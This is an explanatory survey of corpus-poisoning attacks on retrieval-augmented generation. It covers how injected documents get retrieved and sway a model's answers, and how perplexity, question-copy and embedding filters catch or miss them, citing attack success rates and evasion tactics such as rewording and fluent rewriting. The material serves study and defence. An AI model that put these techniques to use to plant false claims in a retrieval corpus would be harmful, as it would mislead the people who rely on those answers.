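# Corpus realism in RAG poisoning: how injected documents blend into a document collection

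## How documents enter a retrieval system and change its answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and passes the most relevant ones to a large language model, which uses them to answer a question. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trace the method to work by Facebook's AI research group in 2020. A language model by itself has only its training data, and where that data is outdated or sparse, it may give a plausible but false answer. With RAG, the operator can give the system new information by adding documents, without retraining the model.

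The system searches a collection of documents called its corpus, which may hold Wikipedia articles, web pages, company manuals or medical notes. In many systems, people outside the operator's control can add to the corpus. This makes corpus poisoning possible, in which an attacker adds documents to change the answers to particular questions. These added documents are called injected documents, while those that no attacker wrote or altered are called clean. Corpus realism is the degree to which injected documents resemble the clean ones around them.

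Experiments only partly support the idea that realistic injected documents do more damage and are harder to find. A document can resemble its neighbours in several unrelated ways, and blending in is not enough by itself to change an answer.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a town library runs a RAG system over its local-history collection, and a visitor asks when the (invented) Marrow Point lighthouse opened.

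Before it can answer questions, the system cuts each document into passages, a step called chunking. Mu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which long passages blur the main point and short ones break up the sense. A forty-page history of the lighthouse might become two hundred passages, one of which gives the opening year as 1874. Most poisoning experiments start from benchmark collections that are already split, so "document" in their results usually means a passage of about 100 words. This can make an attack look more effective than it would be in practice, because chunking can separate the words that get a document retrieved from the words that carry the false claim. *Confundo* (2026) argues that earlier attacks work only when the system does not process the documents first, for instance because they are short.

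Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. One common model produces 768 numbers per passage. The system stores the embeddings in a database. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into eight steps and places the threat to the corpus at this step, where documents enter the index.

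When the visitor's question comes in, the system embeds it too and compares it with every stored passage. A usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

With three numbers instead of 768, the question might have the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), the passage on the lighthouse's opening (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a ferry timetable (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so dividing by length changes nothing, and the passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the timetable 0.36. Some systems use the dot product without dividing by length. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that this makes a system easier to poison, probably because an attacker can then raise a passage's score through its embedding's length as well as its direction.

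The k highest-scoring passages form the retrieved set; k is often 5 or 10. In the notation of Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, for a question q and a corpus D of N documents,

R(q, D) = the top k of σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)), for i = 1 to N

where E is the embedding model and σ the similarity measure. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question against each candidate and reorders the list. It can matter a good deal. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, report that a reranker trained only on harmless documents from the same field filters out much of what existing attacks inject. They then devised an attack that gets past it, even with a single document.

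Finally, the language model F receives the question, the retrieved set and an instruction P, and produces the answer y = F(q, R(q, D), P). It receives no other part of the corpus. If the retrieved set includes the passage with the year 1874, the visitor will probably get the right date.

### Dense, sparse and hybrid retrieval

Search by embedding similarity is called dense retrieval. It can match the visitor's question to a sentence such as "the keeper first lit the lamp in 1874", although the word "opened" does not occur there. Sparse retrieval works from shared words instead. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for each word that the question and the passage have in common, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and corrects for the length of the passage. It is good at names like "Marrow Point" and poor at paraphrase. Hybrid retrieval takes a weighted mix of the two, in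 its simplest form

score = α × dense score + (1 − α) × sparse score

with α between 0 and 1. Mu and colleagues describe hybrid search as the mainstream choice by now, whereas much of the poisoning literature tests dense retrieval alone.

The retrieval method affects what an attacker has to imitate. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) ran 50 attacks that used the dense retriever's internals to tune the injected text. They succeeded 38% of the time against dense retrieval and never against a hybrid. Tuning the text for both kinds of search at once raised the success rate against the hybrid to between 20% and 44%. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested only the search step, on 623 questions from two scientific and medical benchmarks. Five injected documents per question lowered a standard score for the quality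 of the top ten results by 40% to 62%, depending on the retriever and the benchmark. For BM25, most of the damage came from repeating the full question in the document. The hybrid's rankings also shifted with the text that followed the question.

### The two conditions

An injected document changes an answer only if the retriever selects it and the language model then believes it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, made this precise, and most later work builds on their account. Let Γ be the set of injected documents, Q₁ to Q_M the targeted questions, and Rᵢ the answer that the attacker wants for Qᵢ. Let E(Q; D ∪ Γ) now stand for the retrieved set that the poisoned corpus yields for a question Q. The attacker tries to maximise

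(1/M) × Σ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

The bracket equals 1 when the system gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the attack works.

That problem is hard to solve directly, so Zou and colleagues derived two simpler conditions for a single injected document P. The retrieval condition is that P belongs to E(Q; D ∪ Γ), the top k documents for the question. The generation condition is that the model gives the answer R when P is its only context. This second condition only approximates real use, where P usually appears alongside clean documents that contradict it, so a text can meet the condition and still fail to make the model answer R.

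The two conditions can conflict. A document that only repeats the question is as similar to it as possible, but gives the model no answer to adopt. Zou and colleagues therefore built each injected document from two parts, one for each condition. In their black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, and the first part is a copy of the targeted question (query inclusion). In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and uses them to tune that part. The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the language model in either version.

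They tested the method on three public benchmarks: Natural Questions, with 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages; HotpotQA, with 5,233,329 Wikipedia passages; and MS MARCO, with 8,841,823 web passages. For each benchmark they chose 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each, and injected five documents per question. The system also retrieved five documents per question. With Google's 2023 model PaLM 2 as the generator, the black-box attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. Without an attack, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly.

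Zou and colleagues also injected each part on its own, and those results are more instructive than these headline figures. The number of injected documents equalled k, so the retrieval score is the share of the retrieved set that injected documents filled.

| Injected text (black-box) | Natural Questions: share of set / ASR | HotpotQA: share of set / ASR | MS MARCO: share of set / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
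| Question alone | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| False passage alone | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| Both parts | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

A document containing only the copied question is always retrieved but almost never changes the answer. One containing only the false passage reads more like an ordinary document. Leaving out the question makes the attack much less effective on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, but makes no difference on HotpotQA, where the false passages were already similar enough to the questions to be retrieved.

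The 2024 success rates apply to the models of that time. Google has since withdrawn PaLM 2, and when Zhang and colleagues ran the black-box attack with GPT-4o-mini, they measured an ASR of 62% on Natural Questions. The retrieval score was still 0.96, so the documents reached the model about as often but changed its answers less often. Differences in the questions and scoring may also explain part of the gap. Zou and colleagues counted a success if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the output, so a reply that mentions the claim in order to reject it can count. When they checked the outputs by hand, the rates were somewhat lower for some models, for example 92% instead of 97% with GPT-4.

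To be retrieved, an injected document also has to outscore whatever else the corpus holds on the subject. For most questions, a search of the original Natural Questions corpus returns only one correct passage. When Zhang and colleagues added more correct passages in two stages, the retrieval score for the same attack fell from 0.96 to 0.48 and then 0.19, and its attack success rate fell from 62% to 11% and then 3%.

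### Poisoning the corpus and poisoning the retrieved set

Researchers test injected documents in two settings. They either add the documents to the whole corpus and run the retriever, or put them directly into the retrieved set and examine only the answer. Zou and colleagues did both. For the second setting, they used a retrieved set of five documents, of which one to five were injected and the rest were clean. On Natural Questions, the black-box attack success rate was 48% with one injected document, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

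Such a test measures whether an injected document persuades the model, but not whether the retriever would select it, because the experimenter has already ensured that the model receives the document. An attack designed only to control the model's answer can fail at retrieval, as one of Zou and colleagues' comparison attacks did. They adapted a method that searches for a string of characters that makes a language model produce a chosen answer, without considering retrieval. The retriever selected none of the resulting texts, and the attack success rate on Natural Questions was 2%.

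For one injected document per question, the two settings are linked by simple arithmetic. Leaving aside questions that the system gets wrong in the attacker's favour by accident,

overall ASR = share of questions for which the document is retrieved × ASR once retrieved

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, reports all three quantities for 921 questions on the full Natural Questions corpus, with k = 10 and GPT-5-mini as the generator. The injected document was a false passage written naturally in the style of the clean ones, with nothing added to attract the retriever. It reached the retrieved set for about 61.5% of the questions and, once there, produced the attacker's answer 52.1% of the time. The overall attack success rate (ASR) was 32.8%, close to the 32% obtained by multiplying those two rates. A test that placed the document directly in the retrieved set would have overstated the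 risk, reporting a success rate of about 52% instead of 33%.

Korn also tested an attack called CorruptRAG-AK, which copies the question and presents the correct answer as outdated. The retriever selected it almost every time, and the ASR was 83.0%. If the plain passage had always been retrieved and had still persuaded the model 52.1% of the time, retrieval would explain about 19 of the 50 points between the two attacks, and the content of the text the other 31. This split is rough because the questions for which the plain passage was not retrieved may differ from the rest. But it agrees with Korn's own analysis, which, for three of the four system designs tested, attributes most of the gap to the framing of the claim. The ASR of CorruptRAG-AK fell to 45.9% in a system that let the model run its own searches.

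The setup behind these results favours the defender. Korn kept only questions for which the retriever already found a correct passage, so the model always or nearly always had correct information to weigh against the false claim.

A test can be unrealistic even when the injected documents are added to the whole corpus. If five documents are injected and the system retrieves five, the injected documents may displace all the clean ones, as they nearly did in PoisonedRAG. Korn objects that such a test shows whether a model follows what it is given, but not how it weighs conflicting evidence. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) goes further and calls attacks that need a majority of the retrieved set impractical. It defines success on a retrieved set that the attacker has partly corrupted, which suits the question of whether a defender can spot the corrupted part, but its results do not show how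 likely an injected document is to be retrieved. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) measures retrieval separately from the effect on the answer. Before looking at the answer, it records whether an injected document appears in the top k, at what rank, and by what margin it beats the best clean document.

### How small the injected share is

The poisoning ratio is the number of injected documents divided by the number of documents in the corpus. A thousand injected documents in the Natural Questions corpus make

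1,000 / (2,681,468 + 1,000) ≈ 0.037%

or about one in 2,700. Zou and colleagues needed fewer still. Each of their trials targeted ten questions with five documents apiece, so 50 injected documents, some 0.002% of the corpus, were enough to fill nearly every place in the retrieved sets for those questions. The ratio across the corpus and the share of the retrieved set can thus differ by a factor of tens of thousands, and a low ratio is no protection to the person who asks a targeted question. The ratio also counts documents and ignores how long they are. *ToxicRAG* (2026) limits every attack in its main comparison to one document per question and acknowledges that the lengths still differ.

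The proportion of injected documents matters a great deal for detection. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filters a corpus before use, and on Natural Questions it wrongly flagged 1.8% of the clean passages. That is about 48,000 passages, against the 1,000 injected ones in the example above, though Jin and colleagues found that losing them did little harm to the answers because the clean passages repeat one another. In a corpus of 25,000 documents of which 2% are injected, the same error rate would produce about 440 false alarms against 500 injected documents, which a person could sort through in a few days. Many experiments resemble this smaller case. The four corpora in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) hold between 21,000 and 33,530 documents, of which 1.5% to 2.3% are injected. A filter that looks accurate on them may be unusable on a corpus a hundred times larger.

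### What "realistic" can mean

Papers on poisoning call injected documents natural, stealthy or camouflaged, often without saying in what respect. These terms cover at least six kinds of resemblance.

- Wording: the text reads like the clean documents. The most common test is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model.
- Position in embedding space: the document's embedding lies where the embeddings of clean documents lie. One can measure its distance from the clean documents or from the question, and the two may disagree.
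- Similarity among the injected documents: several documents with the same purpose are no more alike than clean documents on one subject tend to be.
- Influence on the answer: the answer depends on the injected document no more heavily than it would on a clean one.
- Fit with the corpus: the document suits this particular collection in subject, format and level of detail. A chatty paragraph about a lighthouse passes in a town newsletter and stands out among legal contracts.
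- Source: the document arrives by a route that clean documents also take. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists Wikipedia edits and indexed web pages among the public routes, and company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties among the private ones.

A document can pass one of these tests and fail another because they measure different things. Perplexity depends only on the order of the words. Similarity among injected documents is a property of the group. Influence depends on the question, the other retrieved documents and the language model, so the same text may decide one answer and not affect another. Fit depends on the corpus as well as the text. Thornton's attacks, some of which worked elsewhere, failed all 25 times in a trial on a Wikipedia corpus. A document's source is independent of its text.

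PoisonedRAG's documents are harder to detect one at a time than by comparing them with one another. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, a perplexity filter lowered the attack success rate only from 62% to 60%, while TrustRAG lowered it to 5%. TrustRAG removes suspicious documents from the retrieved set but also changes how the system uses the rest, which may explain some of the drop. However, Jin and colleagues found the same contrast with filters alone. A detector that examined documents one at a time missed 98.4% of the black-box PoisonedRAG documents, averaged over six corpora, while their own detector, which compares documents with one another, missed 5.7%.

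*CamoDocs* (2026) describes an attack with the opposite profile. Its documents are spread out in embedding space and lie closer to the clean documents than those of the other attacks in the comparison. Their average perplexity under GPT-2, a small language model, was 739 before the attack's own coherence filter and 401 after it, still very high for readable English. An attacker who injects only one document per question leaves no group to detect, but the document's position may reveal it. CorruptRAG's single documents are very close to the question in embedding space because the copied question makes up much of their short text.

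## Fluent text and other surface signs

The most obvious sign of an injected document is text that reads badly. Early attacks on retrieval systems produced strings of unrelated words, and researchers adopted fluency as a standard test of whether a document blends in. That test is now much less useful because any current language model can write a fluent paragraph around a false claim. A copy of the targeted question in the document is a more lasting sign.

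### How perplexity works

A language model reads a text token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and estimates how likely each token is, given the ones before it. Perplexity combines these estimates into one number. For a document d with n tokens w₁ to wₙ,

PPL(d) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ), summed over i = 1 to n

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

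A text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has a perplexity of about 2.8, the fourth root of 64, because the probabilities multiply to 1/64. An attacker might replace one word with another that makes the text more likely to be retrieved but fits the sentence badly. If this lowers one of the 0.25 probabilities to 0.001 and leaves the others unchanged, the perplexity rises to about 11.2.

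In a longer text, averaging can hide such a word. Among 100 tokens of the same kind, the swap would raise the perplexity only from 2.83 to 2.99. Some filters therefore score short stretches of text separately. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested perplexity filters on tampered prompts rather than documents. It used windows of ten tokens, in which that one word would raise the score from 2.8 to 4.9. In those tests, attackers who also optimised their text for low perplexity could almost always pass the whole-text filter, but only 20% of their attempts passed the windowed one.

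The score also depends on the model that computes it. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) measured an average perplexity of 28.4 with GPT-2 and 22.7 with the larger Llama 2 on clean passages from Natural Questions. Figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Setting the threshold

A perplexity filter removes every document that scores above a threshold, and the choice of threshold can determine the result of an experiment. The operator has to set the threshold using clean documents, because nobody knows in advance what an attacker will write. One option is the highest score in a clean sample, so that the filter removes nothing from that sample. Another is the 95th percentile, which removes one clean document in twenty.

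The *CamoDocs* experiments set the perplexity filter's threshold at the highest score of any clean document. On HotpotQA this was a perplexity of about 20,500 (log-perplexity 9.93), whereas the attack's documents averaged 401. With the filter in place, CamoDocs had an ASR of 75.9%, and three older attacks had ASRs between 63.7% and 85.5%. *CamoDocs* attributes its result to the small number of altered words and the attack's coherence filter. But a threshold that high would let through almost anything, including text far more garbled than the attack's documents.

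Qian set the threshold at 50, rounded up from 48.6, the 95th percentile for clean Natural Questions passages. In the test corpus of 361,000 passages, a filter with that threshold would remove nearly 18,000 clean ones. It would presumably remove most CamoDocs documents as well.

Clean documents can score high. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on attacks against Google's language model, gives code, web addresses and mathematics as examples and warns that a single threshold may not suit every subject. In the library's lighthouse collection, a tide table or a keeper's log full of abbreviations would probably score higher than a plainly written false history. A threshold set on one kind of text can also fail on another. When *Baseline Defenses* set its threshold at the highest score in one collection of prompts, the filter flagged about one in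 ten ordinary instructions from a different collection.

In one test, the filter flagged a larger share of clean documents than of the attacker's. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) tested web documents that an attacker had rewritten to rank higher in AI search, while keeping their facts. With a threshold set from 120 clean documents, the filter flagged 15 of 616 rewritten documents (2.4%) and 252 of 5,544 clean ones (4.5%). Before filtering, 345 rewritten documents ranked in the top five results for their questions. The filter removed eight of them, but its other removals moved four lower-ranked rewritten documents into the top five, leaving 341.

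Some documents in a clean corpus have high perplexity, so an attack can raise a document's perplexity without making it stand out. The attack in *Someone Hid It* (2026) alters existing documents, and it raised the perplexity of every document it altered. In collections of around 50,000 documents, most of the altered ones still scored below the hundredth-highest clean document, and none scored above the highest. A filter that removes 100 documents from a collection that size removes only about 0.2% of them, and a stricter filter might have caught many more of the altered ones.

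### From garbled passages to fluent ones

Garbled injected documents date largely from *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, by Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023). They wanted passages that a dense retriever would return for many questions at once, including questions the attacker had never seen. Their method started from an ordinary passage and repeatedly swapped tokens to make it more similar, on average, to a group of sample questions. It did not reward grammatical text. One passage for a group of basketball questions contained "rookie", "bulls" and "baskets" among words unrelated to sport or to one another.

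Some retrievers were very vulnerable to these passages. When ten passages were added to a collection searched with an embedding model called Contriever, at least one appeared in the top 20 results for 98.1% of the Natural Questions test questions. With fifty passages built from Natural Questions, at least one also reached the top 20 for 94.1% of the questions in a financial collection. These rates measure only retrieval, and most of the passages contained no claim that a language model could repeat. When Zhong and colleagues made every passage open with a readable piece of misinformation, at least one of ten passages still reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions.

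The same passages were easy to detect. GPT-2 separated ten of them from Wikipedia passages almost perfectly. Their embeddings were also unusually long, which raises a dot-product score. When Zhong and colleagues capped embedding length, the attack's success rate with fifty passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's accuracy without an attack fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. The passages never worked against BM25 and almost never against dense retrievers other than the one used to build them. Zhong and colleagues did not expect poor grammar to last as a defence, because later attackers might find ways to produce fluent text.

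Attackers soon produced fluent text by having a language model write the document. In PoisonedRAG, GPT-4 wrote the false passage, and the copied question in front of it was also ordinary English. Zou and colleagues found that any perplexity threshold low enough to catch most of the injected documents also flagged a large share of the clean ones. They name cl100k_base as the model that computed perplexity, which is puzzling because it is OpenAI's scheme for splitting text into tokens and does not assign probabilities. Their conclusion has other support, since Zhang and colleagues later found that a perplexity filter hardly affected the same attack.

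*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) shows why the scores overlap. On Natural Questions, the clean documents had a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1, so a few scored extremely high. The injected documents clustered around 12.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Perplexity separated the two groups with an AUC of only 0.548, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. On a collection of financial texts, the injected documents were more fluent than the clean ones, and a filter for high perplexity missed all of them. Filtering out unusually fluent documents instead would have removed the best-written clean ones.

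Optimised text can also be readable. *Adversarial Decoding* (2024) describes a method for generating readable documents that are optimised both to be retrieved and to influence the answer. These documents succeeded about as often as unreadable text, and neither a perplexity filter nor a simple readability check was enough to detect them. In a later test, documents from *MIRAGE* (2025) had a median log-perplexity of about 1.0, similar to clean text, while text from an optimiser that ignores fluency had a median of nearly 5.0.

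Garbled passages also work less well against newer retrievers. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) found that retrievers built on large language models resist optimised passages better than older ones, even when the attacker has full access to the retriever. Passages optimised using one retriever were largely ineffective against another that the attacker could not access.

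### The copied question

Query inclusion, which copies the target question into the injected document, takes almost no computation to get the document retrieved. The question's position hardly matters. On Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 97% with the question at the start of the document and 96% with it at the end. The document reads as normal English, so measuring perplexity does not reveal it. But clean documents seldom contain a user's question nearly word for word.

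*CamoDocs* describes a filter that looks for a near copy of the question in each retrieved document. The filter slides a window as long as the question along the document and measures what share of the characters match the question in order, ignoring case. If the best window scores 0.8 or more, the filter drops the document before it reaches the language model.

Suppose the library's visitor types "When did the Marrow Point lighthouse open?", which has 42 characters. An injected document that copies the question scores 1. A clean passage with the sentence "The Marrow Point lighthouse opened in 1874" shares a run of 32 characters with the question, so it scores 32/42 = 0.76. This passage is kept, but two more chance matches in the neighbouring words would push it over the threshold. A passage with the words "the keeper first lit the lamp in 1874" scores well below the threshold.

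*CamoDocs* tested this filter against three earlier attacks: PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and PIA, which plants an instruction to the language model in the document. All three copy the question. In the main tests, none had an ASR above 12% on any of the three benchmarks with any of the three open models. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Its last column shows the share of questions the system answered correctly when there was no attack, first without the filter and then with it.

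| Benchmark | PoisonedRAG | PIA | CorruptRAG | CamoDocs | CamoDocs plus the question | Correct answers, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% | 75.2% | 7.8% | 49.3% → 49.0% |
| Natural Questions | 7.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 40.4% | 7.2% | 56.1% → 55.6% |
| MS MARCO | 11.8% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 27.7% | 11.9% | 47.7% → 45.1% |

The most informative comparison is between CamoDocs with and without the question, because the documents are otherwise the same. On HotpotQA, adding the question lowered the ASR from 75.2% to 7.8%. Against a different filter, which removes documents with unusual embeddings, adding the question raised the ASR from 41.7% to 71.3% on Natural Questions and from 24.5% to 69.8% on MS MARCO. It made no difference on HotpotQA, where PoisonedRAG's false passages had not needed the question either. Leaving the question out to avoid detection may therefore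 make the attack much less successful. On MS MARCO, CamoDocs avoided the check but still failed on nearly three-quarters of the questions.

With all three models, the filter changed accuracy on clean questions by less than one percentage point on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, but lowered it by 2.5 to 3.3 points on MS MARCO. MS MARCO's passages come from web pages, which may be more likely than encyclopedia articles to print a common question above its answer.

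An attacker can avoid the character match by rewording the question. *CamoDocs* tested this on HotpotQA by giving the three earlier attacks a paraphrase instead of an exact copy. It also replaced the character match with a stronger filter, a small language model that looks for the question or a close paraphrase of it. Rewording did not help the three attacks against this filter, and their ASR stayed between 6.3% and 8.2%, while that of CamoDocs was 72.9%. The stronger filter requires the operator to run another model over the retrieved documents.

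Users can also reword the question, but the test of the character-match filter assumes that they type exactly what the attacker copied. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each targeted question in five ways, PoisonedRAG still filled 83% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions, down from 96%, and its ASR fell from 97% to 87%. The retriever can therefore still find the injected document after a rewording, while the characters may no longer match closely enough for the filter to drop it. The filter's success against exact copies probably overstates how well it would work with real users.

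### What readers notice

Perplexity approximates a person's sense that text reads oddly, which Qian also tested directly. The SilentRetrieval attack starts with a real passage that the retriever ranks first for the question. It changes some words while keeping perplexity within a limit, then has a language model add a sentence that states the false claim in the passage's style. It injects one document per question. On Natural Questions, the document reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, and the system endorsed the attacker's answer for 57.5%. The generator was Llama-2-7B-Chat, now an old model.

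Ten annotators with experience in language-processing research read 600 documents in random order, 150 each of four kinds. They rated each document's fluency, coherence, apparent plausibility and suspiciousness from 1 to 5. Qian combined the ratings for each document and counted it as flagged if its suspiciousness was 4 or higher.

| Documents | Average perplexity (GPT-2) | Share that the perplexity filter flagged | Share that readers flagged |
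|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 28.4 | just under 5%, by design | 7.3% |
| SilentRetrieval | 32.4 | 8.7% | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, as Qian rebuilt it | 412.6 | 78.6% | 56.7% |
| Method of Zhong and colleagues | 847.2 | 94.2% | 83.3% |

The two conspicuous attacks show that the readers could recognise bad text. But the PoisonedRAG figure probably does not apply to the original black-box version, which reads as ordinary English. In Qian's version, each document took 12 minutes to produce and had a perplexity of 412.6, which suggests heavy word-by-word optimisation. That would also explain why Qian's perplexity filter, unlike earlier ones, caught most of these documents.

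The comparison between SilentRetrieval and clean documents is less clear. Readers flagged 22 of SilentRetrieval's 150 injected documents and 11 of 150 clean ones. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p ≈ 0.064. If readers were equally likely to flag both kinds, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. This is just above the usual 5% cut-off, so the difference is not statistically significant.

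The non-significant result does not show that the documents are indistinguishable, only that the study could not rule out chance. If the true rates were exactly those observed, a study of this size would miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take around 300 documents of each kind, twice as many as this study used. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 15 percentage points, so the data fit both no difference and a substantial one. To show that readers cannot tell the two kinds apart, researchers would have to choose in advance the largest difference they would regard as negligible, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

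The other ratings suggest that the difference in suspiciousness is real. SilentRetrieval documents also scored worse than clean ones on fluency (4.03 against 4.52), coherence (3.84 against 4.41) and plausibility (3.71 against 4.38). Qian acknowledges this and says a larger sample may reveal a detectable gap. The mix of documents may also have favoured SilentRetrieval. Half of what the annotators read came from the two conspicuous attacks, and a slightly awkward paragraph may have seemed harmless by comparison.

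Because injected documents are rare, a gap of this size would help little in a large corpus. If one document in 2,700 is injected, only about one in 1,340 of the documents that readers flag would be injected, compared with about one in 240 for the garbled passages. Human review makes more sense where documents arrive one at a time or where something else has already narrowed the search.

Qian also asked three volunteers with Wikipedia editing experience whether 150 passages would survive a first review. They thought 78% of the SilentRetrieval passages would survive, compared with 34% for PoisonedRAG and 12% for the method of Zhong and colleagues. Qian included no clean passages for comparison and treats the result as preliminary.

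### What fluency is worth to an attacker

Fluent wording may help a document get retrieved as well as avoid detection. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers built on pretrained language models give higher scores to documents with low perplexity. They propose that this is why such retrievers often rank machine-written text above human text of similar quality.

Fluency does, however, constrain an attacker who optimises the words of a document. Qian varied the perplexity limit in SilentRetrieval. With a limit of 80, the injected document reached the top ten for 87.9% of questions and the ASR was 59.1%. Tightening the limit to 50 lowered these figures only slightly, to 84.6% and 57.5%. With a limit of 30, the injected documents were on average more fluent than clean ones, but the figures fell to 76.3% and 49.2%. These results are compatible with those of Wang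 and colleagues, who explain how retrievers rank existing documents, whereas Qian restricts the words that an optimiser can choose. An attacker can thus get past a perplexity filter with little loss of effectiveness, and the loss grows only when the text has to be more fluent than the corpus.

Fluency does not make a claim believable. In about 18% of SilentRetrieval's failures, the question concerned a well-established fact, such as the speed of light, and the language model relied on its training instead of the injected document.

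Fluency also does not ensure that the retriever selects a document. Qian tested a version of the attack that left the original passage unchanged and only added the sentence with the false claim. These documents had an average perplexity of 26.1, lower than that of the clean passages, but they reached the top ten for only 38.2% of questions, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 14.7%. The added sentence fitted the passage's style and subject, but it changed the whole passage's embedding, which the retriever uses for ranking.

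## Position in embedding space: near the query or near the clean documents

An injected document's distance from the question largely determines whether a dense retriever selects it, while its distance from the clean documents on the same subject determines how well it blends in. Copying the question into the injected document brings it much nearer to the question but not much nearer to the clean documents.

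### How the two distances can differ

Suppose that the clean passages about the Marrow Point lighthouse lie at an angle of 70° to the visitor's question, and an injected document lies at 25° to it. A smaller angle means a higher cosine similarity, with 0° giving 1 and 90° giving 0. The injected document could then be anywhere from 45° to 95° from a clean passage, depending on its direction. If the two directions are unrelated, the cosines multiply:

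cos(injected, clean) = cos 25° × cos 70° ≈ 0.91 × 0.34 ≈ 0.31

This is an angle of about 72°. The injected document is much closer to the question than the clean passages are, but it is about as far from the clean passages as the question is.

Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, measured a similar pattern in retrieved sets. Clean documents had an average similarity of 0.82 to one another, while injected documents averaged 0.35 to the clean ones. *TrustRAG* (2025) describes single injected documents as scattered among the clean ones, but illustrates this with only one question. Position also depends on the type of attack. The injected documents in *CamoDocs*, which leave out the question, lie nearer to the clean ones. When an attacker injects several documents for one question, those documents usually lie closer to one another than to the clean ones. *GuardRAG* (2026) found this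 in 896 of 900 cases. Thornton instead measures distance from the centre of the whole corpus, because a document written for one question may lie unusually far from it.

The angle between a document and a query is hard to interpret without knowing the retriever, because a document's rank depends on how near the competing documents are, which varies between retrievers. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) compared toxic statements with 50 unrelated web-search questions, using each statement both alone and with the question added. With the E5 retriever, the statements alone had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to the questions (47°), and none reached the top ten. With MiniLM, the statements with the question added had a lower similarity, 0.62 (52°), but a third of them reached the top ten.

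### Why a copied question outranks clean documents

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, measured how close clean documents are to the queries that retrieve them. For five sets of medical questions, they retrieved the five best passages for each question from a corpus of medical textbooks. With the Contriever retriever, the average angle between the questions and their passages was between 69° and 72°. Two random batches of questions from a medical exam were also about 70° apart, though they do not name the retriever used for that comparison. The best textbook passages may therefore have been no closer to a question than another exam question was.

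This gap leaves room for an injected document. One that contains only the question lies at or near 0°, and an attacker can add a good deal of other text before it is as far away as the clean passages. Xian and colleagues explain why the added text does so little harm to the ranking with a property that they call orthogonal augmentation. Let q be the question, p the added text, q ⊕ p the two joined together, and f the retriever's embedding function. If the embeddings of q and p are nearly perpendicular (orthogonal), then

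f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) + v, where v · f(q) ≈ 0

The added text moves the embedding by v, which is roughly perpendicular to the question's embedding. Taking the dot product of both sides with f(q) gives

f(q) · f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

A retriever that ranks by dot product therefore gives the longer document about the same score as a bare copy of the question. Suppose the question's embedding is (2, 0) and the added text moves it by (0, 1). The document's embedding is then (2, 1), and its dot product with the question is still 4. A clean passage of length 2 at 70° to the question scores only about 1.4.

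A retriever that ranks by cosine similarity does penalise the added text, because the sideways shift changes the angle between the document and the question. In the example, that angle grows from 0° to 27°. But the shift would have to be about 2.7 times as long as the question's embedding for the angle to reach 70°, since tan 70° ≈ 2.7.

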